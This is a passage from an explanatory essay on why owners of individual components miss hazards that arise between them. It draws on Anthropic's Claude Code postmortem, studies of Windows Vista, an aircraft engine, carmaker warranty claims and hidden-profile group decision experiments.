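Anthropic says each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. This made the causes hard to separate, but it doesn't mean that the changes made each other worse. By Anthropic's dates, only the effort and caching changes overlapped, for 12 days, although InfoQ calls all three "overlapping" in its headline. The length limit came six days after the caching fix.

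There is a simple way to tell overlap from interaction. If change A alone lowers quality by *a* points, change B alone lowers it by *b*, and the two together lower it by *c*, then

interaction = *c* − (*a* + *b*)

Suppose one change alone lowers quality by 2 points and another alone lowers it by 3. If both together lower it by 5, their effects add up. If they lower it by 9, the extra 4 points come from the interaction between them. To measure that interaction, engineers have to test the system with neither change, with each one alone and with both. Anthropic reports no such test for the effort and caching changes. Both affected the model's reasoning, so they may well have interacted, but nobody outside the company can tell.

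The effort change was an ordinary trade-off in a single setting. The caching bug is harder to classify. Claude Code did not do what its designers intended, so strictly speaking a component failed. But the API correctly followed the instruction it received, and the model responded as well as it could with the history it had. The owners of those two parts could have tested them thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

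The length limit looks more like a true interaction, because Anthropic writes that it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", though the evidence is thin. Removing one line from a complete prompt shows only what that line does alongside the others. Engineers would also have to test the line without the other changes to learn whether it would do harm on its own.

The clearest interaction in the episode was between the display change and the caching bug. The display change was harmless by itself, and its owner had no obvious reason to think about idle sessions, but it hid the bug from the people looking for the cause.

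The engineers' predictions were therefore mixed. They correctly predicted that lower effort would reduce intelligence somewhat. They also had reason to suspect that shorter answers might do the same, and they tested for it. They missed the caching bug completely. That gives the pessimists some support, but the test that would have caught the bug is easy to describe. It would leave a session idle for an hour, resume it, and check a few turns later whether the reasoning was still there. Rushby described the same difficulty, that the check is simple once someone has thought of the property.

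All this comes from an account that Anthropic wrote after the event, without recording what each engineer expected. InfoQ quotes a user who suspected that the caching change was really meant to cut costs. It also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from studying code first towards editing it straight away. Her results fit Anthropic's explanation fairly well, although Anthropic doesn't confirm all of her claims in the postmortem.

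### What the designers of a captioning system expected

The designers' expectations turned out to be wrong in a study of the captioning system that added a computer to a picture of a teddy bear. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) asked which of the system's three components would be most worth improving: the visual detector, the language model or the reranker, which picks the final caption. The language model receives only the detector's words, not the picture.

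Building a better version of each component just to see what happened would have taken months of engineering, so the researchers paid people online to imitate one. The procedure had four steps:

1. Workers rated the system's captions for 1,000 pictures.
2. Other workers corrected the output of one component. For the detector, they added or removed words. For the language model, they marked sentences that were clumsy or made no sense. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions.
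3. The researchers put the corrected output back into the system and ran the remaining components as usual.
4. Workers rated the new captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

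The designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. It helped less, because corrections to the detector had to pass through the language model, which often couldn't use them, while corrections to the reranker went straight into the final caption.

This is about as close as the evidence comes to a tested prediction. It counts against the idea that a view of the whole system is enough, because the people who guessed wrong had designed the system and knew how its parts fitted together. But Nushi and colleagues mention the assumption only briefly, and it was about which improvement would help most. Predicting a hazard is a different task, and may be easier or harder.

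As the blender and teddy bear captions showed, it can be hard to tell which component is to blame, and correcting one can make a caption worse. Some corrections may even have made the captions slightly worse overall. When workers corrected only the detector's verbs, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%, because the language model wrote nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". The difference, about seven pictures in 1,000, could be chance. Correcting only the nouns raised the share to 69.1%, more than correcting both nouns and verbs did (68.0%). The detector's owner would have seen better scores after either correction, verbs only or nouns only.

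The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and correcting everything at once gained 29.1, so the formula for interaction gives a surprisingly small 1.6 points. On average the components were almost independent, although they clearly interacted for some pictures. An average can hide such interactions, just as the invented summariser's 95% hid its poor record on passing remarks.

The complete set of corrections cost $1,850. For that price, a company can measure its system instead of guessing about it. The method works only if people can read and correct what passes between components. It would suit the summariser and the risk filter, because a worker could put the missing remarks back into the notes and run the filter again. It wouldn't work where components exchange long lists of numbers that people can't interpret.

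### Three reasons why an owner might miss a hazard

Neither the postmortem nor the captioning study says much about what owners are thinking when they miss something. Interviews are better for this, and they suggest three explanations. For the owner of the summariser, they would look like this:

- **The owner cannot know.** Nobody has told the owner that the risk filter reads the notes.
- **The owner does not look.** The owner could easily ask who uses the notes but checks only the average share of facts that survive.
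- **The owner does not think it is their job.** The owner knows that the notes lose worrying remarks and expects the filter's owner to deal with it.

The remedy depends on why component owners miss a failure. An owner who cannot know about the problem needs information. An owner who doesn't look for it needs a reason to, such as a required test. If two owners each think the problem belongs to the other, someone has to decide whose it is.

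### Owners who cannot know

The broadest evidence comes from *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou, Lewis and Kästner, 2021), which reports interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations. About half of the interviewees worked mainly on machine learning, and nine were software engineers. The researchers deliberately looked beyond the largest technology companies, compared what they heard with published research, and sent a draft to the interviewees. The ten who replied all broadly agreed with it.

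In 13 of the organisations, a team built the model first and others designed a product around it. In another 13, a team added a model to an existing product. Either way, the people building the model often got only a vague goal, such as predicting something accurately, and had to guess what the product needed. Many had to understand the whole product before they could build their own part, and some talked to customers directly instead of going through the product team.

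Other teams also changed their data without warning, and one interviewee described shared tables with up to 10,000 columns that nobody kept track of. In that position, even a careful owner can't foresee how a change elsewhere will affect the model.

Only two organisations developed the model and the product in parallel. Nahar and Lewis found that these two had fewer problems with requirements, because the data scientists could reject unrealistic ones early. Two organisations are too few to prove much, but we would expect this result if missing information caused the trouble. The interviews are also somewhat one-sided, because in several organisations the researchers could speak to only one person, and they interviewed few managers and no customers.

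In a smaller study, *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues (2024) interviewed two engineers and two data scientists who were building a system to help people in Rio de Janeiro settle legal disputes. The whole team attended meetings about the rules the system had to follow. But the engineers and data scientists worked in separate groups, each with its own planning and daily meetings, and didn't always know what the other group was doing. Errors appeared when they connected the model to the rest of the system. The interviewees got on well, but thought working together more closely could have revealed some of these errors sooner.

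Sometimes no one has written down how the whole system works. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system. Only two of the 30 were engineers, so the study mostly reflects the views of people who review systems rather than build them.

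More recent interviews suggest that newer AI products are no easier to understand. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on other companies' language models. Seventeen had trouble turning their evaluation results into improvements. Some results were too vague to act on. One team learned from a user that its chatbot sounded patronising, but not whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the answers. Others were precise but no more helpful. One interviewee asked what a team should do with a score of 4.6 out of ten if nobody knew what had caused it. Another had to write a separate set of tests to trace a problem to a combination of six things.

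People who can't tell which component caused a failure they have already seen would probably have struggled to predict it. This argument is limited, because a prediction can be less exact than a diagnosis. For example, the filter's owner could suspect that summaries leave out worrying remarks without being able to explain any particular missed alert.

The problem is worse when the components belong to different companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal argument rather than a study of engineers, lists three plausible reasons why a company that uses an AI system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, in which case it appears only once the system is in use. More openness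 would help with the first problem but do little about the other two.

### Owners who do not look

Some component owners could find out more about the whole system than they do. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people for half an hour each about how they look for hazards. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering. One interviewee had noticed that smaller organisations tended to think about the hazards of individual models without considering the product around them. Several said that formal methods took too long for teams that change their software constantly.

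Some organisations may prefer not to look for possible failures. Martelaro and colleagues heard that companies had been discouraged from examining hazards because a written record could make them culpable later. The researchers approached 37 people to get eight interviews, and they suspect that the subject put people off. One company instead paid a bonus to employees who reported a possible failure that later happened, but this gives nothing to an employee whose warning leads colleagues to prevent the failure.

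What managers ask for also affects whether engineers look for failures. The model teams in Nahar and Lewis's study seldom received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. Only two interviewees from those teams had received any requirement about fairness, and many said fairness wasn't a concern for them yet. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, a research scientist explained that product teams tend to set aside work on risks if it doesn't count towards how the company measures their performance. A component owner under that pressure may never try to predict hazards that they are capable of foreseeing.

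There is some evidence that developers think of safety mainly in terms of local faults. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) combined interviews with a survey and found that developers consistently took "AI safety" to mean concrete engineering problems such as false statements, privacy leaks and unreliable software. This evidence is weakened by the interview method, because the interviewers steered the conversation further towards such problems when they thought it necessary. A developer who talks about false statements may also have thought about the rest of the system without mentioning it.

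### Owners who think it is someone else's job

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) argue that modular work itself teaches people to ignore what happens outside their own module. They interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most readily accepted that AI systems could do harm, but they nearly always thought preventing it was someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team.

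An engineer who built machine translation demos knew that translations can be biased, but he didn't think it was up to him to correct this. He expected the next engineer to know about the bias and thought that the client who deployed the system was responsible. He also declined full responsibility for the framework he used, because other people had written it. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual reality software for the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

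Both men could see the parts of the chain on either side of their own. They could have said something useful about the risks if anyone had made it part of their job. Widder and Nafus observe that developers could recognise harm once they stepped outside their role as engineers. Brooks worried that programmers who can't see past an interface will make mistakes, while Widder and Nafus worry that they will stop feeling responsible for what is on the other side.

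The interviews fit that explanation, but they can't show that modular work is the cause. The engineers also worked under deadlines, for companies that wanted to sell products, and Widder and Nafus accept that profit plays a part. Most of the harms discussed were misuse or bias, not faults between components. An engineer who feels no responsibility for what a customer does with the software might still care whether it works with a colleague's.

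Responsibility can be unclear inside one company too. A product manager in Rismani and colleagues' study asked who should check whether a dataset used to test several products was representative. The responsibility could fall to the research team that made the dataset or to the managers of the products that relied on it. If each group expects the other to check, neither will find gaps in the dataset, even gaps that both would recognise at once.

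Later publications often repeat this point, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how shared responsibility can leave nobody answerable for a failure, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes developers who answer only for the parts they control. Both cite Widder and Nafus. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that poor records along the chain make it hard to find where something went wrong, so each company can plausibly blame another.

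### Which explanation fits best

The three explanations often apply together, and information hiding can contribute to all of them. An owner who relies only on interfaces sees less of the other components, has less reason to ask about them and can more easily regard them as someone else's work. It still matters which explanation applies, because telling the summariser's owner about the filter does little good if that owner already knows and is waiting for the filter's owner to act.

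The caching bug in Claude Code fits the first explanation best. Anthropic's staff had many checks but couldn't reproduce it even after users complained. An AI reviewer later found the bug when it could read the related code, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem. Engineers did look for harm from the length limit but used too narrow a set of evaluations, and they knew about the harm from the effort setting but underestimated it.

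Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone thought these problems were someone else's job, although that attitude was the main theme of Widder and Nafus's interviews. This may be because Widder and Nafus asked about harm to people far from the developers, while Anthropic was explaining why its own product had got worse. A company is also more likely to say publicly that a bug was hard to find than that its engineers didn't feel responsible for it.

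None of these studies tested how many of the whole system's hazards engineers could predict from a description of one component. The interviewees described their own work from memory, and people may prefer to say that they couldn't have known something than that they didn't check. Still, engineers and data scientists in many kinds of organisations complain about missing information, so it is reasonable to believe that owners often lack the information they need to foresee a hazard. How many hazards they would foresee with that information is much less certain. The designers of the captioning system could see every component, and they still misjudged which one was limiting the system's performance.

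## Does the structure of an organisation predict which faults it misses?

If owners miss hazards because they lack information, faults should be most common where that information is hardest to get. This might be in a component that many teams change, or between two components that affect each other but whose owners never talk. Researchers have looked for this pattern in Windows, an aircraft engine and cars. Several counted problems that appeared after the product went on sale, most of which the company had presumably missed.

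### Windows Vista and the organisation chart

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, asked whether Microsoft's organisation chart could be used to predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail. They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the operating system. For each one, they combined the record of who had edited its code with the chart of who reported to whom, and compared the result with failures in the first six months after release.

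They used eight measures, which they explained with a file called A.dll at an invented company.

| Measure | Value for A.dll |
|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the file and still work at the company | 32 |
| Engineers who edited it and had left by the release | 0 |
| Edits | 250 |
| Depth of ownership: the level in the hierarchy of the person whose staff made over 75% of the edits | 2 |
| People who report to that owner, as a share of the division | 7 of 30 |
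| Edits made by the main division | 200 of 250 |
| Editors who report to the owner | 5 of 32 |
| Divisions that made over 10% of the edits | 2 |

Division heads are at level 0, so the owner of A.dll is two levels below them. Nagappan and colleagues expected code to be safer when its owner was lower in the hierarchy. If the edits add up to 75% only at the level of a senior manager, the person responsible may not know the code well enough to judge a risky repair. They expected departures to do harm because engineers who leave take the reasons for earlier decisions with them. Even without departures, Vista had little continuity among its engineers. A binary from an earlier version of Windows had 31 engineers on average, and only two of them had worked on it for Windows Server 2003.

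The researchers built a statistical model from a random two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the others were prone to failure. They repeated this 50 times. On average, 87% of the binaries the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone binaries (its recall). The researchers then compared models based on different kinds of data across the whole system.

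| Data used for the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Microsoft's organisation chart and edit records predicted later failures better than the bugs its testers had found before release. If 1,000 binaries were failure-prone, the organisational model would find 840 of them and raise about 134 false alarms, while the model based on pre-release bugs would find 629 and raise about 223.

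The result is impressive, but the comparison is less clean than it looks in the table, because the number of edits is both an organisational measure and one of the three measures of change to the code. Nagappan and colleagues tested the model on other binaries from the same release, whereas a company would want to predict failures in the next release. They also counted failures in each binary without separating faults inside it from faults in how it worked with other binaries, so the study shows where Microsoft missed faults but not whether those faults were interaction hazards.

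### Interfaces and conversations in an aircraft engine

A study of the PW4098, an aircraft engine made by Pratt & Whitney, deals more directly with what happens between components. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, asked experts which of the engine's 54 components depended on which others. One component might limit another's shape, for example, or pass heat or vibration to it. A separate team designed each component, so the researchers also asked the teams whom they had gone to for technical information and compared their answers with the experts'.

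The same method works on a small scale for the invented chat assistant. Suppose four teams each own one component: the summariser, the risk filter, the chat model and the review screen that shows alerts to reviewers. In the table below, "interface" means the row's component depends on the column's, and "talk" means the row's team asks the column's team for information.

| | Summariser | Risk filter | Chat model | Review screen |
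|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summariser** | – | | Interface, talk | |
| **Risk filter** | Interface | – | Talk | |
| **Chat model** | Interface, talk | | – | |
| **Review screen** | Interface | Interface, talk | | – |

Let *Dᵢⱼ* be 1 if component *i* depends on component *j*, and *Cᵢⱼ* be 1 if team *i* asks team *j* for information. Both are otherwise 0. The share of interfaces that nobody attends to is

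unattended share = Σ *Dᵢⱼ*(1 − *Cᵢⱼ*) ÷ Σ *Dᵢⱼ*

Two of the five interfaces (40%) are unattended, meaning that no conversation covers them. In both, people rely on the summariser's notes without asking what the notes leave out. The filter's team and the chat model's team also talk to each other, although there is no known interface between their parts.

In the engine, the experts identified 569 interfaces, of which 220 (39%) had no matching conversation. The two sets of answers agreed in 90% of the cells, but that figure overstates the match because most cells were empty in both. In the small example, they agree in nine of the twelve cells, although two of the five interfaces have no matching conversation.

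Sosa and colleagues also report which interfaces the teams did discuss. They called an interface strong if it involved several kinds of dependency and mattered a lot to how the component worked. The figures by strength for interfaces within a group of teams can be calculated from their other totals.

| Share of interfaces with a matching conversation | Strong | Weak | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a group of teams | 87% | 72% | 81% |
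| Between groups | 54% | 45% | 48% |
| All | 72% | 53% | 61% |

About 80% of the unattended interfaces lay between groups. Teams were only slightly more likely to attend to a strong interface with another group than to a weak one, and the difference could be chance. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that people had often mistaken strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones.

Teams were least likely to discuss the interfaces between systems that the designers had separated most cleanly. Six of the engine's eight systems were modular, so each had interfaces with only a few neighbouring systems. The other two had parts that ran throughout the engine. Teams discussed 36% of the interfaces between two modular systems, compared with 54% of the interfaces between one of these other two and another system. Clear interfaces reduce how much teams need to talk, but teams may also stop discussing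 the dependencies that remain.

Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent this with a regularly updated document that listed each system's requirements. Sosa and colleagues describe two cases in which teams followed the document, saw no need to meet a team in another group, and missed loads between their components that the document didn't mention. Two major setbacks in the programme came from strong interfaces that teams in different modular systems had not dealt with. Early tests revealed one, which damaged hardware and forced the company to redesign parts and rebuild test engines. The other appeared only after the first engines had entered service, and it cost substantially more to fix.

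Two teams may not discuss an interface and still not miss a hazard. Some of the undiscussed interfaces had not changed since the previous engine, and teams in the same group sometimes got what they needed through a third team. In the small example, the filter's team could learn about the notes from the chat model's team, which talks to the summariser's team. The researchers also didn't count faults for each interface, so we can't tell how much more often the undiscussed ones caused trouble. The study covers a single engine, and Sosa and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to every industry.

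There were also 74 conversations between teams whose components had no known interface, and 25 of these linked different modular systems. Many concerned real dependencies that the experts had left out but that engineers had noticed because of their experience with earlier engines. The company later set up teams to look after some of these dependencies.

### When engineers work on several components

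In software, one engineer may change several components, so a table with one team for each component is too simple. Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and colleagues developed a more general calculation. Let *A* be a matrix that records which components each engineer changes, and *D* the matrix of dependencies. The coordination that people need is

*R* = *A* × *D* × *A*ᵀ

where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry in *R* counts the dependencies that run from one person's components to another's.

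Suppose Ana works on the summariser, Ben on the filter, and Cleo on both the filter and the review screen. Ben needs to coordinate with Ana because the filter depends on the summariser, so their entry is 1. Cleo and Ana's entry is 2 because both of Cleo's components depend on the summariser. Cleo and Ben's entry is 1 because the review screen depends on the filter. If only Cleo and Ben talk, one of the three necessary links exists, so the fit between dependencies and communication is 1/3.

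Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, studied this fit in large software projects. Larger gaps between the coordination people needed and the coordination that took place were associated with more software failures, and a closer fit was associated with higher productivity. Cataldo and Herbsleb also criticise the usual argument for modules because it treats dependencies as fixed. Who needs to talk to whom can change from week to week as people take on new tasks, while the organisation chart stays the same. The main weakness of this kind of research is that it has to rely on computer records, which don't include conversations over lunch.

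### Change orders and warranty claims

Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, compared the warranty claims for each subsystem of a carmaker's vehicles with how well the engineers had coordinated. Warranty claims give a measure of the faults that reached customers. Reliable Plant, a trade publication, reports that the carmaker refused to let the researchers study emails and phone records because this would be too intrusive. They used engineering change orders instead. Engineers file these forms whenever they release or alter a part, and the forms record who made the change and which other parts and engineers it affects.

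The researchers used these forms to build one network of connections between subsystems and another of contacts between engineers. A subsystem had a "coordination deficit" when its technical connections exceeded the communication around it. Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty claims in both the 2005 and 2006 model years.

For 2006, the statistical model took account of earlier warranty claims, the numbers of parts and engineers, the share of new parts and several other factors. The coefficient for the deficit was 2.44. The deficit had a standard deviation of 0.068, so a subsystem with a deficit one standard deviation larger would have about

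2.44 × 0.068 ≈ 0.17

more warranty incidents, in whatever unit the study used, against an average of 4.54. That is an increase of just under 4%. The effect is statistically clear but modest, and a company that wanted far fewer warranty claims would need to do more than get its engineers to talk.

Wallace Hopp told Reliable Plant that, according to managers in the industry, about 40% of their quality problems came from design. His team traced roughly 20% of those to poor communication, which implies that poor communication accounts for about 8% of all quality problems. This is a rough estimate based partly on managers' impressions, and it treats a correlation as a cause.

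In Gokpinar and colleagues' data for 2005, warranty claims rose with the number and intensity of a subsystem's connections up to a point and then fell. Hopp's explanation is that everyone expects the most complex subsystems to cause trouble and gives them plenty of attention, while simple ones don't need much. People tend to overlook the ones in between. The summariser is a plausible example, since it looks routine next to the chat model but three other teams may rely on it.

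### Does it matter where teams work?

*Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) found almost no difference in failures after release between Vista binaries whose engineers worked in one place and those whose engineers were spread across several, even though distance makes conversation harder. The difference was even smaller after allowing for the number of engineers.

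Herbsleb's *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* describes a similar pattern in delays at the telecommunications company Lucent. Tasks split between sites involved more people than comparable tasks at one site, and the number of people, rather than distance itself, strongly predicted delay.

*In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011) found that spreading a subsystem's design across more of the carmaker's sites was associated with late work and more design errors, especially for subsystems with many connections to others. This doesn't quite contradict the Vista result, because the errors were recorded during design, and engineers can correct them before a car goes on sale. Physical parts may also be harder to discuss at a distance than code.

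Both results could be true if distance matters mainly when people have to work out a complicated dependency together. Either way, two teams in the same building can ignore each other as thoroughly as teams on different continents, so a company that wants to find neglected interfaces should check which teams talk to each other.

### The evidence for strong ownership

Studies of code ownership count against getting more people involved in each component, even though these findings might seem to favour it. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Christian Bird and colleagues at Microsoft and two universities examined Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted engineers as minor contributors to a component if they had made less than 5% of its changes. Components with many minor contributors failed more often, even after they allowed for the size and complexity of the code.

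Later replications had mixed results. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) found a similar link in several Microsoft products, this time at the level of files and folders. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014) found only a weak link in seven open-source projects. Open-source contributors often discuss changes in public and have others review them, which might make an occasional contributor less risky. The difference could also come from how the projects recorded their faults.

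The Microsoft result supports component ownership. Someone who rarely works on a component is less likely to know the assumptions behind its code, and Brooks and Parnas would both have expected mistakes. The result doesn't conflict with the engine study, because changing a component is different from asking about it. A company could let only a few people edit the summariser while encouraging everyone who relies on the notes to ask its owner questions.

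Bird and colleagues also noticed that a minor contributor to one component was often a main contributor to a connected component. These people know something about how the two fit together that the first component's main owner may not. Keeping them out of the code could prevent careless changes, but it could also remove one of the company's few links between the teams. Having the owner review their changes would probably be better than banning them.

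### Hard components attract more people

Nobody assigned teams to components at random in any of these studies. Managers put more people on difficult components, which are likely to fail more often whoever works on them. This alone could produce much of the apparent effect of organisational structure.

In an invented example, half of 200 components are hard and half are easy. Hard ones fail 40% of the time and easy ones 10%, regardless of the number of teams.

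| | Hard components | Easy components | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many teams | 80 | 20 | 32 + 2 = 34 |
| Few teams | 20 | 80 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Components that many teams work on fail more than twice as often as others, and the organisation chart predicts failure quite well. Yet reorganising the teams would not prevent any failures. The prediction would still help a manager decide what to test, but not how to divide the work.

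Failures can also affect the organisation. When a component is in trouble before launch, managers send engineers to help, which raises the counts of engineers and edits. A similar effect may hide a real benefit of communication in studies of it, because teams talk to each other more once they have found a problem.

This objection applies most to the Vista study, because its organisational model didn't account for the complexity of each binary. The car study had more safeguards, but its highly connected subsystems also tended to have larger coordination deficits (the correlation was 0.52 in 2006), and the published 2006 results estimate the two effects in separate models. Some of the apparent effect of poor coordination may therefore come from the difficulty of highly connected subsystems.

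Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the most connected subsystems should have had the most warranty claims, but they had fewer than moderately connected ones. In the same data, subsystems with more engineers had slightly fewer claims after adjusting for other factors, though this evidence is weak. The engine study also traced two expensive faults to particular conversations that never took place. These are only two cases, but they show how the harm came about, which a correlation can't do.

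### What carries over to AI

Measuring a mismatch requires a list of the dependencies. Pratt & Whitney's experts could list them reasonably well because they had built similar engines before, but they still left out some interfaces that mattered. In ordinary software, a program can find many of the dependencies by checking which parts of the code call each other.

AI systems have dependencies that neither method would find reliably. For example, two reward signals with separate code and separate owners still affect each other through their weights, but a matrix based on the code would have an empty cell for that pair. The owners wouldn't be talking to each other either, so the calculation would find zero mismatch and give the company a good score because nobody had recognised the dependency.

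For AI teams, then, it may be more useful to look at conversations between teams whose components have no known interface. In the engine, these conversations often pointed to dependencies that the experts had missed. An AI company could ask these teams what they talk about and add any dependencies it finds to its list. It could also look for evaluation scores that move when another team changes its component, which would reveal some dependencies that run through training.

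The organisational measures would need changing as well, because they count edits to code, and an engineer can change a model's behaviour a great deal by altering one line of a training configuration or replacing a dataset. If AI agents make many of the edits, the number of engineers is also a weaker guide to who understands the component. The size of an AI laboratory shouldn't be an obstacle, since Nagappan and colleagues thought the measures would work for groups of about 30 engineers with three levels of management.

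Nahar and Lewis's interviews and the Rio de Janeiro study suggest that AI teams have problems when they work separately, but neither study counted faults or measured who talked to whom. It is reasonable to expect AI companies to miss more hazards where the owners of connected components don't talk, but the size of the effect in cars and engines is weak evidence of its size in AI.

Even a complete matrix would record only whether people talked, and OpenAI's testers did talk about their doubts before the GPT-4o launch.

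## Why warnings do not reach the people who can act

Getting all the component owners into one meeting may not bring scattered warnings together, because people who meet to share what they know tend to spend the time on what everyone already knew. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone.

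### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each student read descriptions of the candidates, privately noted a preference and then joined a group of four to reach a decision. Other students had rated the 16 facts about each candidate as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive facts, while B and C had four each. All three had four negative facts, so A was the best choice.

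In some groups every member read all the facts. In others, the researchers gave half the facts about each candidate to everyone and divided the rest among the four members. One version looked like this:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive facts each member read | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Negative facts each member read | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive facts the group had in total | 8 | 4 | 4 |
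| Negative facts the group had in total | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B looked best to each member because each knew only two of A's eight good points and one of B's four bad points. Together, the members knew all of these points.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read all the facts, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups whose members had each read only some of the facts, only 18% did, although the researchers had told all the students that other members might know things they didn't.

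Discussion made the mistake slightly more common. In the version above, 61% of students preferred B before they talked and 75% afterwards. When facts were divided, students remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it. They didn't remember significantly more of its bad points, which they would have learned by pooling their facts.

People who disagreed with the rest of their group had little success. In 25 groups, three members first preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of these groups, and the other chose someone nobody had first supported. The seven groups that found candidate A even though the facts were divided among their members all began with at least two members who preferred A.

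The launch of the invented chat assistant could easily be a hidden profile. Everyone at the launch meeting knows the two good test scores. Only the summariser's owner knows that the summariser drops 40% of passing remarks, and only the filter's owner knows that the filter reads only the notes. A reviewer who reads real conversations knows that users often mention a crisis in passing. None of these facts is alarming alone, so nobody has a strong reason to bring one up.

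### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact that he or she knows. A fact that one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all four know has a chance of

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

In a meeting of twelve, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up (about 99%), while a fact that only one person knows still has a 30% chance. Inviting more people may therefore bring in more useful facts without making any one of them more likely to come up. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a more recent study with hidden profiles, notes that larger groups have tended to talk longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, without necessarily making better decisions.

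Stasser and Titus also expected people to argue for the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, those preferences come from an unrepresentative set of facts, so members tend to leave out the facts that would change their colleagues' minds. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes how groups also repeat shared arguments more than unshared ones, and people often fail to allow for this. If three people at the launch meeting mention the summariser's 95% score, a single test can sound like three reassuring results.

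People may give a fact too little weight even after someone mentions it, because they tend to judge new facts by whether those facts fit their existing preferences. Later experiments found that almost half of groups would fail to solve hidden profiles for this reason, even if their members exchanged every relevant fact.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large difference. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members each had all of them. If this figure compares success rates, and 80% of fully informed groups succeed, then 10% of the other groups would. If it compares odds, as meta-analyses often do, about 33% would.

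These experiments show how badly groups choose when the shared facts point the wrong way, but not how often that happens at work, because the researchers arranged the facts to mislead people. In many real meetings the shared and unshared facts probably favour the same choice, so the group can choose well without pooling everything. People in most of the experimental groups also had no reason to expect a particular member to know something the others didn't. Engineers know who owns which component, which could make the effect weaker in a company if people remember to ask.

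### What has reduced the effect

In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about facts everyone already knew, but only how much they discussed facts that not everyone knew affected the quality of their decisions. A longer meeting is therefore unlikely to help if people spend the extra time going over test scores they have all seen.

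People's beliefs about the task also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. The researchers told some groups that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others that they didn't. When important clues were divided among the members, the groups told they had enough evidence did better. Asking "is this good enough?" at a launch meeting invites people to make a judgement, while asking "how could a worrying remark fail to reach a reviewer?" gives them a specific answer to look for.

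Researchers have also tried making people argue for assigned positions. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups using such a procedure discussed more shared and more unshared information than groups that talked freely. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. It also warns that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a group needs the most help. Given these limits and Kroll and colleagues' doubts about devil's advocates whom nobody takes seriously, the technique is worth trying but hard to rely on.

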